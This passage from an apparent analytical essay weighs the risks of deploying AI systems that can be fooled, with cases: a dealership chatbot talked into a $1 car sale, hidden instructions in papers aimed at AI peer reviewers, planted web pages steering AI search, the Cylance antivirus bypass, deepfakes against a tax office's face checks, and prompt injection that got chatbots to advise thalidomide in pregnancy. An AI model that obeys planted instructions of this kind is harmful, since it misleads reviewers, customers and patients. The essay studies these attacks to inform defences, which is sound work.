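| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Central | Grounds for human approval | Only in threat planning | One reason for the limit | Human approval and monitoring |
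| Raff and colleagues | Part of the cost of an attack | Part of the cost of an attack | Central | Reduced by restricting access | Random audits |
| Vandenburgh | Not considered | Not considered | Central | Matters if inputs can't be secured | Human checks, briefly |
| EU AI Act | Central | Considered when adding high-risk uses | Not named | Not named | Human oversight |
| Belfer Center | Central | Not mentioned | Part of the likely damage | Part of the ease of attack | Human oversight and audits |

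Reversibility gets the least attention, although a deployer can often assess it in advance by asking who would undo a wrong decision, how, and how long it would take. The attacker's motive is much harder to judge and can change as soon as the system controls something valuable, so a test based on severity is safer when one error could be disastrous. When errors would be minor, a severity test is likely to reject many systems that would never have caused trouble, and a test based on motive makes more sense.

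### A case on which the tests disagree

Suppose a company wants an agent to read the 1,000 CVs described above, choose whom to interview, and send the invitations and rejections without human review.

Under David C's suitability test, the company imagines a stranger with the agent's powers. If the agent can only send standard letters to people who have applied, the stranger could waste some interviewers' time and annoy some candidates, which the company could probably tolerate. But the agent would still break the rule about privileges. An applicant has no authority to invite himself to an interview, so an agent reading his CV shouldn't have that authority either.

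The six agencies would probably forbid the agent. CVs contain personal information and the decisions affect people's careers, so the task is hard to call low-risk and non-sensitive. Raff and colleagues would see a special need for a robust model at a government department or at the firm that sells the agent to hundreds of employers, but not at an ordinary company. Vandenburgh's argument implies that the company shouldn't rely on the approvals, since applicants write the text themselves and want a particular result, and 9% of the shortlist is fraudulent. The EU AI Act classes AI recruitment as high-risk but doesn't ban it. From December 2027, the provider could sell the agent in the EU if it judged the residual risk acceptable and met the Act's other conditions, including human oversight.

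Part of the disagreement is about whose loss counts. For the company, the error is small and easy to reverse, because an interviewer will probably notice within half an hour that a candidate can't do the job. But if the company interviews a fixed number of people, each fraudulent candidate takes the place of an honest one, who is rejected, never learns why, and cannot appeal. For her, the error is neither minor nor reversible, and her right to fair treatment is one of the interests Article 9 protects.

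The company could satisfy most of the tests by having the agent only recommend candidates and having a recruiter read the 55 approved CVs, with any hidden text made visible, before sending invitations. An applicant's text could then no longer trigger an invitation by itself, and the recruiter could give cheats' places to the next people on the list. The recruiter would still not have to read most of the 1,000 CVs. The six agencies might object anyway, because an agent would still be handling sensitive information about strangers.

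## Does the weakness matter when little is at stake?

Often it doesn't. A company can reasonably use a system that is easy to fool if a wrong output costs a few dollars, someone soon notices it and staff can undo it. Under the break-even rule, the company can tolerate many attacks when it loses little from each success. Noticing errors early limits how often a trick can be repeated. A trick that costs $20 each time costs $60 if staff spot it after the third success, but $60,000 if they spot it after the 3,000th. If staff can cancel an order before it ships, a successful trick may cost almost nothing.

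Deployers tend to judge the stakes by their own losses, but an error that does the company little harm can seriously hurt someone else.

### A car for a dollar

In December 2023 a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, had a ChatGPT-powered chatbot on its website. The supplier, Fullpath, estimated that several hundred dealers were using its chatbots. Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) describes how Chris White, a musician and software engineer, got the chatbot to write computer code. His screenshots spread, and other people began to play with the chatbot. One of them, Chris Bakke, got it to agree to sell him a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar. Futurism's *Wheeling and Dealing* quotes the chatbot as calling this "a legally binding offer".

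Business Insider reported that the offer was not binding, and there is no sign that the dealer lost a car. After an automatic alert about unusual traffic, Fullpath quickly switched off the chatbot on that site. Journalists who tried Fullpath's chatbots about a day after the story broke found that they would discuss only cars, according to The Autopian's *Chevy Dealer's AI Chatbot Allegedly Recommended Fords, Gave Free Access To ChatGPT*. Nobody published a figure for the harm, which seems to have consisted of lost staff time, some ridicule and the temporary loss of the chatbot.

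Fullpath's chief executive said that failed attempts far outnumbered successful ones and that some people kept trying for hours. But the success rate hardly mattered because, as far as these accounts show, the chatbot could only write messages. A sale still needed an employee, and no employee would sell a new car for a dollar.

The dealer was safe from Bakke partly because his price was absurd. Another exchange from the same episode is more worrying because the discount looked ordinary. The Decoder reported that Colin Fraser posed as a manager at the dealership and told the chatbot what to offer. The chatbot cut the price of a 2020 Chevrolet Trax from $18,633 to $17,300 and added extras, including a weekend at a resort. A busy salesperson might have honoured the 7% discount.

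### When the company has to honour the answer

A chatbot can cost its owner money even if it can't sell anything. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot said passengers could claim the reduction after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It linked to a page with the airline's policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

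In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal disagreed, because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. Customers didn't have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

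This chatbot made an ordinary error that nobody had induced, but the legal test also bears on manipulation. Moffatt had to prove that he had relied on the answer and that doing so was reasonable. Bakke could hardly have proved this about a one-dollar car, and neither could Fraser about a price he had dictated himself. But if an outsider planted false text on a page that a chatbot used for its answers, an innocent customer who believed the result might have much the same claim as Moffatt.

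The sum was trivial for an airline, but if the chatbot had given the same answer to 1,000 bereaved passengers, the damages would have been about $650,000. Passengers who didn't complain would have borne the loss themselves.

### Hidden instructions to reviewers

Many researchers who review papers for scientific conferences and journals now use a language model to help, often against the rules. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei found hidden instructions in 17 papers from 14 institutions in eight countries, according to *AI Prompts Trick Academics Into Giving Research Only Positive Comments* (Crouse, 2025). The instructions, in white or tiny text, asked AI reviewers for favourable comments. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that an audit from the same month found 18 such papers. These were preprints, which authors post online before formal review, so neither count shows that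 an instruction changed a decision.

The Decoder (2025) reported that a professor at KAIST in South Korea called the practice unacceptable and said one paper would be withdrawn, while Waseda University in Japan defended the practice as a response to reviewers who use AI.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rejected that defence. ICML's *Publication Ethics* compares a hidden request for praise to a bribe, which is misconduct even if the reviewer isn't supposed to accept it. The organisers found a few cases among the papers they had accepted for 2025. They reported the authors but let the papers stand, because the conference was about a week away and people had probably booked their travel. For 2026, ICML announced "cascading" rejections for prompt injection and other abuse of peer review, a term that suggests an author's other submissions can be rejected too.

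### How much the instructions change the scores

The measured effects range from none to total. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, had ten models review 1,000 papers submitted to another large conference, ICLR 2024. Human reviewers had favored acceptance in 43% of their ratings. GPT-5-mini favored acceptance for 54% of the papers, and for 100% once Keuper put a short instruction to praise the paper in front of the text. Three models barely reacted to this instruction or to one that asked for low scores, but more than half of their scores weren't options on the review form, so they would have made poor reviewers even without the inserted instructions.

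The same model was much harder to sway in another test. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5-mini 1,441 papers and found that a general instruction to be positive raised ratings only modestly, while instructions aimed at particular parts of the review form had a much larger effect. One likely reason the general instruction had only a modest effect is that they had shown the model an example paper for each possible score and told it to look hard for weaknesses. In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2025) also found that hidden prompts made no difference when he asked the model for criticism.

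A small test in *Publish to Perish* (2025) found no clear effect from hidden text. This result is less reassuring because the model already gave the two papers average scores of 8 and 8.3 without it, which left little room for the scores to rise.

In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison of 12 models on 898 papers, using an instruction that software could read but people couldn't see. They counted how many papers that a model had rated below 8, the score for "accept", reached that score after the instruction was added. The table gives some of their results for papers from ICLR 2023.

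| Model | Papers rated below 8 at first | Share of those raised to 8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.7% | 91.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 29.5% | 69.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 4.9% |

A reviewer who uses GPT-5.4 therefore runs a much smaller risk than one who uses Gemini 3 Flash. But Gemini 3 Flash had already given about 70% of these papers an 8 or higher, so its scores were of little use even without manipulation. Results also varied between conferences. With GPT-4o-mini, manipulation raised 94.1% of NeurIPS 2022 papers to 8 or higher, but only 25.8% of ICLR 2025 papers, so a test on one batch of papers is a poor guide to another.

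Better detection of hidden text would not end the problem. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* describes experiments in which rewording whole papers, without changing the science, raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points. The most effective hidden instructions raise scores much more, but rewording leaves nothing suspicious to find, and a conference can hardly forbid authors to improve their prose.

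### The reviewer as deployer

In many of these cases, the deployer is a single reviewer who pastes a paper into a chatbot. The reviewer saves an afternoon and risks little if the chatbot is fooled. But researchers with competing papers risk rejection, since a conference with limited places may turn down a better paper and accept the manipulated one.

ICML's organisers used the same trick to test how common this was. Some reviewers for the 2026 conference had agreed to use no AI. The organisers hid an instruction in every submitted paper that told any language model to include two phrases, chosen at random from a list of 170,000, in its review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers caught 795 reviews by 506 of these reviewers, about 1% of all reviews, and rejected 497 papers connected with 398 of the reviewers. In earlier trials,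 most models had followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. The true number of violations is probably higher, because a reviewer who rewrote the chatbot's text could escape detection.

This is unusually good evidence that hidden text works outside the laboratory, although these instructions were to write harmless phrases, and a model might be less likely to follow an instruction to give praise.

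The method can also harm authors who did nothing wrong. When NeurIPS adopted something similar for 2026, the computer scientist Sören Auer noticed the hidden text in a paper he was reviewing and rejected the paper because he thought its authors were cheating. He withdrew the rejection after finding the same text in a second paper, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). He suspects that other reviewers may have made the same mistake without correcting it.

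A conference can also use AI openly and limit what depends on it. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at the AAAI-26 conference, where each of 22,977 papers received one clearly labelled AI review costing less than $1. The review contained no score or recommendation and replaced no human reviewer. A hidden request for a high score therefore could not have raised a score directly, although it might still have softened the criticism.

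Even so, 13.8% of the reviewers and senior members who answered a survey said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. If they were typical, the AI reviews affected somebody's judgement of at least 3,000 papers. Much of that influence was presumably for the better, as nearly half of them said the AI review had raised concerns that a person would have struggled to catch. But the same influence gives people a reason to manipulate the reviews.

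### Search answers that anyone can plant

AI search tools write answers from web pages, so a false page can lead to a false answer. Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, tested this in early 2026. He posted an article on his website that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists and cited a championship he had invented. He says in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* that this took him 20 minutes. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), Gemini, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within a day, but Claude was not.

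The page needed no hidden instruction, because the tools accepted its claims as true. But Germain had chosen a question on which there was probably no other information, so his test is weak evidence about well-covered subjects such as the safety of a common medicine. It was also a single demonstration, so it can't provide a success rate.

The commercial version is more common and harder to call a lie. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain cites a study of questions about the "best" product of some kind, in which ChatGPT cited a company's own blog post ranking that company first in roughly 44% of cases. Some of those companies may deserve their ranking, and a citation at least lets the reader see who wrote the post. But Germain points out that a traditional search engine sends people to the page, where they can judge the source. A reader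 who sees only the AI tool's summary may take it for a neutral opinion.

Suppose a planted ranking reaches a million people, and 1% of them buy the product and overpay by $20. Together they lose $200,000. Each buyer loses too little to complain, and most will never learn that the manufacturer wrote the ranking, so these errors are unlikely to be reversed. The company that runs the search tool loses nothing unless people stop trusting it.

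### Low stakes for whom?

Hidden text in a CV looks equally minor to an employer, and it is unclear how often applicants use it successfully. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* says the trick works "at least in theory", whereas the security specialist Schneier (2025), in *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*, saw the prompts in papers as an extension of hidden instructions in CVs.

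Suppose that 500 employers use the same screening product, and each holds 200 interviews a year. If applicants who trick it take 1% of the interviews, each employer wastes only two a year, which is a small loss. Across all the employers, however, honest applicants lose 1,000 interviews, and with each one perhaps a one-in-ten chance of a job. The same person may lose several, because a trick that works on one employer's system will probably work on the others.

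Adding up everyone's gains and losses would miss much of this harm, because somebody still gets each job and one applicant's loss is largely another's gain. The honest applicants' complaint is about fairness, and it would be just as strong if the employers had lost nothing. EU law partly reflects this, since it classes recruitment systems as high-risk however little a bad choice harms the employer.

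The car dealership stood to lose money from the error, but it could also see the error and correct it. A rejected applicant or author usually has no way to see or correct the error that hurt them.

### When the stakes rise

A use that was harmless at first can become dangerous without any change to the model. The car dealer's chatbot had little to give away. If the dealer connected it to customer records to answer questions about repairs, the same tricks might extract addresses or loan details, and the leak could not be undone.

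When a chatbot can act automatically, no employee has the chance to reject the sale of a car for one dollar. If the chatbot could take deposits or issue discount codes, Fraser's $1,333 discount might go through before anyone read the conversation. The dealer would then need a fixed limit on discounts, even if the chatbot had worked well until then.

Reliance is harder to notice because nobody decides on it. Staff who check every answer in the first month may check one in 50 by the end of the year, and other companies may start to feed the answers into their own systems. A deployer can track how often staff overrule the system. If that rate falls towards zero, the system may have improved or staff may have stopped checking. The deployer can test whether staff are still checking by inserting a few deliberate errors.

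A loss that one business can tolerate can become serious when many businesses suffer it. If 300 dealers each honoured one false discount of $1,333 a month, each would lose about $16,000 a year, which might pass for ordinary haggling, but together they would lose $4.8 million. No single dealer would see the pattern, so the supplier, which can read all the dealers' logs, would have to look for it.

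## Are filters and identity checks worth using if cheats can beat them?

A filter is usually worth using even if cheats can beat it, because the attacks it misses would have arrived anyway. An identity check is riskier, since a person who fools it may gain money or access he couldn't have had otherwise, and its value depends on what it replaces.

People will try to beat both filters and identity checks. Attacks may be a tiny share of the inputs in many other uses of AI, but everyone who sends spam wants to get past the spam filter.

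### Missed attacks and wrongly granted access

Suppose a company receives 1,000 malicious emails a day and a filter catches 900 of them. Spammers then learn to evade the filter, and it catches only 300. Staff now face 700 malicious emails a day, up from 100, but they would face 1,000 without the filter. It is still worth using if the harm it prevents outweighs its price and the harm from blocking genuine emails.

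Suppose a bank lets people apply for loans with a face check on their phones, which saves $5 per application compared with a visit to a branch. One applicant in 10,000 is an impostor. Half of the impostors fool the face check, although a clerk would have stopped them, and each steals $100,000. The average loss is $5 per application, which cancels the saving. A spam filter that missed half of all spam would still be useful.

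A check added to an entrance that used to be open works more like a filter. If a website used to admit anyone who claimed to be 18, a child who fools its new age check gains no new access. A filter can also become more like an identity check. If a company used to hold suspicious files for an expert to review and now opens every file its malware detector approves, each attack the detector misses does harm that the old procedure might have prevented.

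### An antivirus product that anyone could study

In July 2019, researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber showed that they could get known malware past CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that used a neural network to judge files. They added harmless text to the malicious files and left the malware itself unchanged. TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* reports that, in their tests, the trick worked on all of the top ten malware programs for May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384.

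Cylance's own tests found that the trick worked 50% of the time, according to *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public warning from the CERT Coordination Center, a US group that tracks software flaws. The group thought the trick took little effort at either rate and that unsophisticated attackers could use it.

The weakness may have come from an attempt to reduce false alarms. SC Media reported that Cylance's programmers had marked certain files from a popular video game as safe, perhaps to keep the product from mistaking them for malware. The researchers found that the model was biased in favour of the game, and they took their harmless text from the game.

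Cylance sold the product to home users, so a criminal could buy a copy and test altered files on his own computer, where Cylance would have little chance of noticing his failed attempts. For this reason, Raff and colleagues, who advise most companies against robust models, called robust machine learning one of the only viable options here. They also pointed out that the trick was old. Researchers had described a similar attack on spam filters in 2005, and several defences against it already existed.

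Cylance learned of the flaw on 18 July and sent its customers an automatic update three days later. The update checked for signs of tampering, stopped a few features of a file from outweighing all the others, and removed the features easiest to manipulate. Cylance called the flaw "fully remediated", but the CERT Coordination Center expected the update only to stop the published trick and make similar ones harder to find. It thought the remaining features almost certainly left enough room for tampering. It inferred this from neural networks in other fields, such as face recognition, and knew of no public evidence on whether malware files are as easy to manipulate.

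A customer had little reason to remove the product before the update arrived. Suppose it normally caught 95% of malicious files, and the trick worked on 85% of the files it would have caught. If attackers altered 100 of every 1,000 malicious files, the product would still catch about 869. If they altered all 1,000, it would catch about 140, and the customer might be better off spending the money elsewhere. The CERT Coordination Center advised customers to install the update and add other layers, such as scanning downloads and email before they reach a computer. It told developers to keep using older methods, such as lists of known malware, alongside machine learning.

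### A spam filter with other defences around it

The attack on Proofpoint's spam filter took more work. The filter added information to the emails it processed, and the attackers used that information to train an imitation of its model. They then found emails that fooled the imitation, and some of these also fooled the real filter.

Raff and colleagues thought no particular repair was necessary, because the attack left several other parts of Proofpoint's detection system untouched and the system as a whole remained useful. They cite only Proofpoint's own response for this, which is weak evidence of how many of the emails those other parts would have stopped. But the reasoning is sound for any filter with several layers, such as Facebook's spam detection, because a spammer has to get past all of them. The deployer can also make the model harder to imitate by keeping its scores out of the emails.

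### The tax office that trusted faces

The fraud against a Chinese tax office, disclosed in 2021, shows the greater danger of an identity check. The office used face recognition to confirm who was submitting an invoice. The fraudsters stole people's photographs and used them to make deepfakes, computer-generated videos that responded to the check as a live person would. They then sent invoices in those people's names and collected about $77 million.

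A face is a poor password because photographs of it are easy to find and its owner can't change it once someone has copied it. Raff and colleagues argue that the office made itself needlessly vulnerable. They would have preferred fingerprints, or better still a cryptographic key, a secret number that each business receives after registering in person. The business signs its invoices with the key, which a fraudster can't do with a photograph of the owner, and the office can check the signature without seeing the key.

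Thieves can steal keys, owners can lose them, and a corrupt clerk could issue one to the wrong person, but the office can cancel a stolen key and issue a new one. In-person registration is also expensive. If 500,000 businesses each spent $50 on it, the total would be $25 million, about a third of the $77 million the fraudsters took. This comparison relies on hindsight, because another office with the same face check might never lose that much. Still, the office could have foreseen that a payment system would attract people willing to put great effort into cheating it.

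### How spoof testing works

Suppliers of face checks often advertise that they have passed a test under ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing whether a biometric system notices a fake. Testers hold up printed photographs, play videos on a screen or wear masks in front of the camera, and also have real people use the system normally. They then calculate two error rates:

attack error rate = fakes of one type accepted as real people / all fakes of that type

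genuine error rate = real people rejected as fakes / all real people tested

The standard abbreviates these rates as APCER and BPCER. Testers report the attack error rate separately for each type of fake, because an average can hide a serious weakness. If a system accepts no photographs, no videos and 30% of masks, the average is 10%, but a competent attacker will use a mask.

Suppose a system accepts 5% of fakes and rejects 2% of real people. In 100,000 checks, 1,000 of which involve fakes, it accepts 50 fakes and rejects the other 950, along with 1,980 real people. About two-thirds of its rejections are therefore of honest people, and the deployer needs a way to let them in that a cheat can't also use.

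ISO/IEC 30107-3 describes how to test and report but sets no pass mark, so saying that a system was tested to it means little without the error rates. If testers try 300 masks and none succeeds, the true success rate for masks like those is probably below 1%. That result doesn't apply to a better mask that the testers didn't try.

The standard covers only fakes presented to the camera or other sensor. An attacker can also send a deepfake straight to the software in place of the camera's picture, which requires a different test. If the tax-office fraudsters did this, even a perfect score under the standard would not have shown whether the office's system could stop them.

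### Face checks for age

Facial age estimation is a simpler task than face recognition, because the system only guesses someone's age from a selfie. It is also easier to cheat in one respect, since a child who wants to pass for 18 can use almost any adult's face, whereas a fraudster who wants somebody's tax refund needs that person's face.

The UK has required strong age checks for online pornography and some other harmful content since July 2025. In its *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), the communications regulator Ofcom counted over 69 million completed checks at 32 services in the second half of 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. More services offered facial age estimation than any other method.

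Users have fooled such systems with video-game characters and simple disguises. In a survey by the charity Internet Matters, a mother said she caught her 12-year-old son drawing a moustache on his face with an eyebrow pencil, and that the system then judged him to be 15 (Euronews, 2026). That would get him past an age limit of 13 but not one of 16. Nobody knows what age the system would have given him without the moustache, so the case doesn't show how much the disguise helped.

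Estimates of how many children get past age checks vary widely. In the Internet Matters survey, 46% of children said the checks were easy to bypass and 17% said they were difficult. Newswav's *Some children are drawing on fake moustaches to bypass online age checks* reports that 32% admitted to bypassing them and that one in six parents had helped their child do so. But in Ofcom's research, 5% of children said they had bypassed age checks and 16% thought they could, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks across platforms*.

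Part of the gap may be due to what each survey counted. The methods children described to Internet Matters included typing a false date of birth, which doesn't involve fooling an AI system. Ofcom concludes that circumvention "appears low" but warns that some children may not report it. None of these figures gives the share of disguises that work, which a service would need to know to compare face checks.

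Ofcom also found that, on average, 57.8% of the users who completed a check at these services were judged to be over 18, or over a higher threshold the service had set. This figure doesn't measure accuracy, because the rest could be children whom the systems correctly stopped or young-looking adults whom they wrongly stopped.

Many children never have to fool an age check because the service they use doesn't ask for one. Almost half of the pornography services that children visited in Ofcom's research had no age checks. Australia banned under-16s from major social media platforms in December 2025. Biometric Update's *Ofcom identifies 4 age assurance methods as highly-effective for 16 year-olds* reports early evidence from the country's eSafety Commissioner that most of the children who still had accounts had never been asked for an age check. A platform that hasn't checked most of its child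 users would protect more children by checking more accounts than by buying a face check that is harder to fool.

### Why regulators keep the checks

Regulators accept that some children will get past age checks. In a statement quoted in Cybernews' *UK social media ban could expand online age checks*, Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, compared the checks to alcohol laws, which don't completely stop underage drinking. According to Biometric Update, Ofcom found that 8% of children online try to reach pornography and that age checks are an effective deterrent. Checks can deter curious younger children even if determined older ones can beat them.

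The checks are also cheap for the services. Ofcom estimated a median cost of about £0.06 per check. If one user in ten is a child and the system stops only half of them, the service pays about £1.20 for each child it stops. The indirect costs can be much larger, because many pornography sites lost visitors and advertising revenue when they introduced checks, while some sites without checks became more popular.

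Regulators object to checks that are needlessly easy to fool. Ofcom fined a pornography company registered in Belize £1 million, and an Ofcom director said the company's face check lacked liveness detection, which looks for signs that a real person is in front of the camera (reported by Biometric Update). Ofcom also wants services to use a "challenge age", a threshold above the legal limit. A service with a limit of 16 might accept only people who look at least 17 and ask everyone else for other proof. A higher threshold stops more children but also turns away more people who are old enough.

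The UK government plans its own social media ban for under-16s, which it expects to bring into force in spring 2027. Ofcom published its *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026) on 29 October to inform Parliament's debate on the ban. Ofcom accepts four methods: matching a face to photo ID, bank records, digital identity services and facial age estimation. TechRadar's *Ofcom reveals age-check methods for UK social media ban* reports that Ofcom considers facial age estimation best as a secondary check. In its summary, *Ofcom To Issue Guidance On How Age Checks At 16 Can Support* (2026), the law firm Lewis Silkin expects services to use photo ID as a fallback when facial age estimation isn't enough. That is a problem for the roughly 150,000 people aged 16 and 17 in the UK who have neither a passport nor a driving licence.

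Ofcom plans to report on evasion a year after the ban starts, so better evidence will take time. TechRadar cites research by the phone company EE in which 42% of children aged 11 to 15 said they planned to get around the restrictions. It also reports Ofcom's admission that the Online Safety Act has made "no significant change" to the harmful content that children see. That is disappointing, but the finding covers many kinds of content and all of the Act's rules, so it doesn't isolate the effect of age checks.

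Most of these checks were added to services that used to let anyone in, so a child who fools one is usually no worse off than before. Evasion is therefore a poor reason to abolish them. A better reason is the burden they put on everyone else. Adults have to hand over photographs or documents that criminals might steal, and many of the services that Ofcom examined gave people no way to appeal against a wrong result.

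### Four safeguards outside the model

Raff and colleagues recommend several safeguards that leave the AI model as it is. Their usefulness depends on the system.

**Entry barriers.** A company can require a credit card or a security key before anyone may use the model. Raff and colleagues say that the barrier should be harder or riskier to beat than the model. This suits a fraud detector for registered customers, but not an email filter, which has to accept messages from strangers. In the UK, requiring a credit card can make an AI age check unnecessary, because people must be 18 to have one.

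**Random audits.** Checking a sample of decisions helps a deployer estimate how many attacks succeed, but it may be slow to catch the first one. Suppose one approved invoice in 1,000 is fraudulent and the tax office investigates 1% of approvals. On average, it would approve 100,000 invoices, about 100 of them fraudulent, before it found the first fraud. It would do better to investigate a larger share of the biggest payments. The auditors also need fresh evidence, such as a phone call to the business, because a good deepfake may fool them too.

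**Regular retraining** may stop attacks prepared against the old model from working. Raff and colleagues give quarterly retraining as an example and admit that it is slow. A criminal who finds a trick at a random point in the quarter can use it for about six weeks on average, whereas Cylance sent out its update in three days. Retraining also doesn't help if the new model has the same weakness.

Adding a second, independent check can make an impostor much less likely to succeed. If he has a 10% chance of fooling each check, he has a 1% chance of fooling both. A face check and a cryptographic key are nearly independent, because a deepfake doesn't help him steal a key. A face check and a voice check are less independent, because one video of the victim may provide the material to fake both.

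Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) makes a strong case for layers of protection, but a second check adds protection only if people have to pass both. The services that Ofcom examined offered three methods on average, and some let users who failed one try another. If a child has a 5% chance of fooling each of three methods and may try them all, his chance of getting in rises to about 14%. Services have a good reason to offer a choice, because some people lack a passport or a bank account, but each alternative gives cheats another opportunity.

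### When a filter makes people careless

A filter can do more harm than good if people trust it too much. Suppose staff fall for 4% of malicious emails, so that 1,000 emails produce 40 victims. If a filter removes 900 of them, staff would have to fall for more than 40% of the rest before the company was worse off, which is unlikely. But if spammers have learned to beat the filter and it removes only 300, a rise from 4% to 6% is enough. The company may not notice that the filter has become less effective, because it still sees hundreds of blocked emails reported every day.

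The company can measure the effect by sending staff harmless test emails before and after it installs the filter. It should also be wary of cancelling other protection to help pay for the filter. A Cylance customer who had dropped every other defence would have had nothing to stop the altered malware.

Parents face a similar risk with age checks. A parent who believes that a platform has excluded all children under 16 may stop asking what their 13-year-old does there. The platform may become less vigilant too. Ofcom looked at the number of under-18s that dating services had detected among their existing users, and noted that a low number could mean either that the age checks worked well or that the services rarely caught the children who got through.

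## Should medical AI that can be misled be used in patient care?

Medical AI that can be misled should still be used for many medical purposes if trials show a benefit and a qualified person checks the output. The case is much weaker for chatbots that advise patients directly, because no one with medical training checks their answers before patients see them.

### An early warning about fraud

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues gave an early warning about medical AI in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Science, 2019). An image classifier labelled a photograph of a harmless mole benign with over 99% confidence. After the researchers added faint, calculated noise to the photograph, the classifier labelled the mole malignant with 100% confidence.

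Finlayson and colleagues expected people to mislead medical AI for money. US insurers increasingly use machine learning to check claims, and doctors already adjust their records to get claims approved. Some bill for a more expensive service than they performed. Others stay closer to the rules. The Endocrine Society, for example, advised doctors treating patients with obesity to enter the specific conditions that make up metabolic syndrome instead of the code for the syndrome itself, because insurers would probably reject that code in combination with obesity. If an insurer paid for mole removals only when a classifier found signs of cancer, a fraudster could add noise to photographs of harmless moles to make the classifier label them cancerous.

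A fraudster could more easily send a photograph of somebody else's mole than add calculated noise to an image. Finlayson and colleagues expected fraudsters to try this first and to turn to noise only after insurers began checking whose mole it was. An attacker who can reach a hospital's scans can also change what they show. *CT-GAN* (2019) describes software that adds or removes signs of lung cancer in a three-dimensional scan. Yisroel Mirsky and colleagues, who developed it, reported that three radiologists found cancer in 99% of the scans with a fake tumour. Making a model resistant to faint noise would not prevent this attack, because the altered scan does show a tumour.

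Finlayson and colleagues suggested computing a digital fingerprint of each image when it is captured, so that investigators can tell whether anyone altered it later. This would reveal both the noise and the fake tumour. But rotating an image can also be enough to fool a classifier, and the fingerprint would not show that a dermatologist had angled the camera to get the result they wanted.

Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, objected that such checks would also stop doctors from correcting a system's mistakes. Suppose an insurer's model rejects a request for a painkiller that a patient badly needs, and the doctor rewords the record until the model approves it. The insurer may consider this an attack while the doctor considers it a correction, and often nobody can establish who is right about a single case. A hospital that restricts changes to its records should therefore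 give doctors an open way to overrule the system.

In 2019 Finlayson and colleagues knew of no sophisticated attacks in healthcare that used manipulated inputs to fool AI. They thought regulators might do more harm than good by holding back vulnerable systems until developers made them robust, since the systems could improve care for millions and robust ones were not close to ready. Slee replied that postponing the problem hides part of the cost and so makes AI look cheaper than a doctor.

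### Planted instructions in medical advice

Language models have since made manipulation much easier. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. Their program added a hidden instruction to one of the patient's messages. Some instructions promoted a product, such as red ginseng, in a way that suited the patient's complaint. Others cited invented research in favour of a dangerous drug, such as thalidomide for a pregnant woman with nausea, even though it causes severe birth defects.

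The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 manipulated conversations (94.4%) and in 4 of 108 ordinary ones. Each model faced the same 12 scenarios three times, so the 108 conversations are closer to 36 separate tests.

The paper also reports success in 33 of 36 extremely harmful cases (91.7%) and 42 of 45 highly harmful ones (93.3%). These results appear to be swapped, because the paper lists five extremely harmful scenarios (45 conversations) and four highly harmful ones (36 conversations). The failures also fit this explanation. Claude 3 Haiku refused thalidomide all three times, and the other three failures involved opioids for coughs, which the paper classes as highly harmful. The correct figure for extreme harm is probably 93.3%, which hardly changes the conclusion.

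The researchers then tried the thalidomide scenario on three leading models of 2025. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gave the unsafe advice in all five attempts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave it in four out of five.

These rates apply only if the attacker already has access to the conversation. Lee and colleagues suggest that an attacker might use a malicious browser extension or plug-in to alter the patient's message before it reaches the model. But someone with that much control over the browser could also rewrite the chatbot's reply on the screen, and no improvement to the model would prevent that. A better reason to worry about the model itself would be a false instruction in a web page or medical record that the chatbot reads. The experiment didn't test this, and a model has more reason to obey the patient's own message than a document it has looked up.

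Lee and colleagues conclude that it is too early to let such models advise patients. They found that the models usually follow an inserted instruction, but their results do not show how often anyone would insert one.

Medical tests also lag behind model releases. Models released in 2026, such as Claude Opus 5, resist prompt injection far better than older ones in general, non-medical tests, but the newest models that Lee and colleagues tested date from 2025. *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (2026) reports that, of six public chatbots, ChatGPT and Claude refused every request to write health disinformation, while Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Gemini had substantial weaknesses. It tested how chatbots respond to users who want false text, which is a different problem from patients receiving it unknowingly. A hospital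 choosing a model today would have to run its own tests of planted instructions.

### False details in the question

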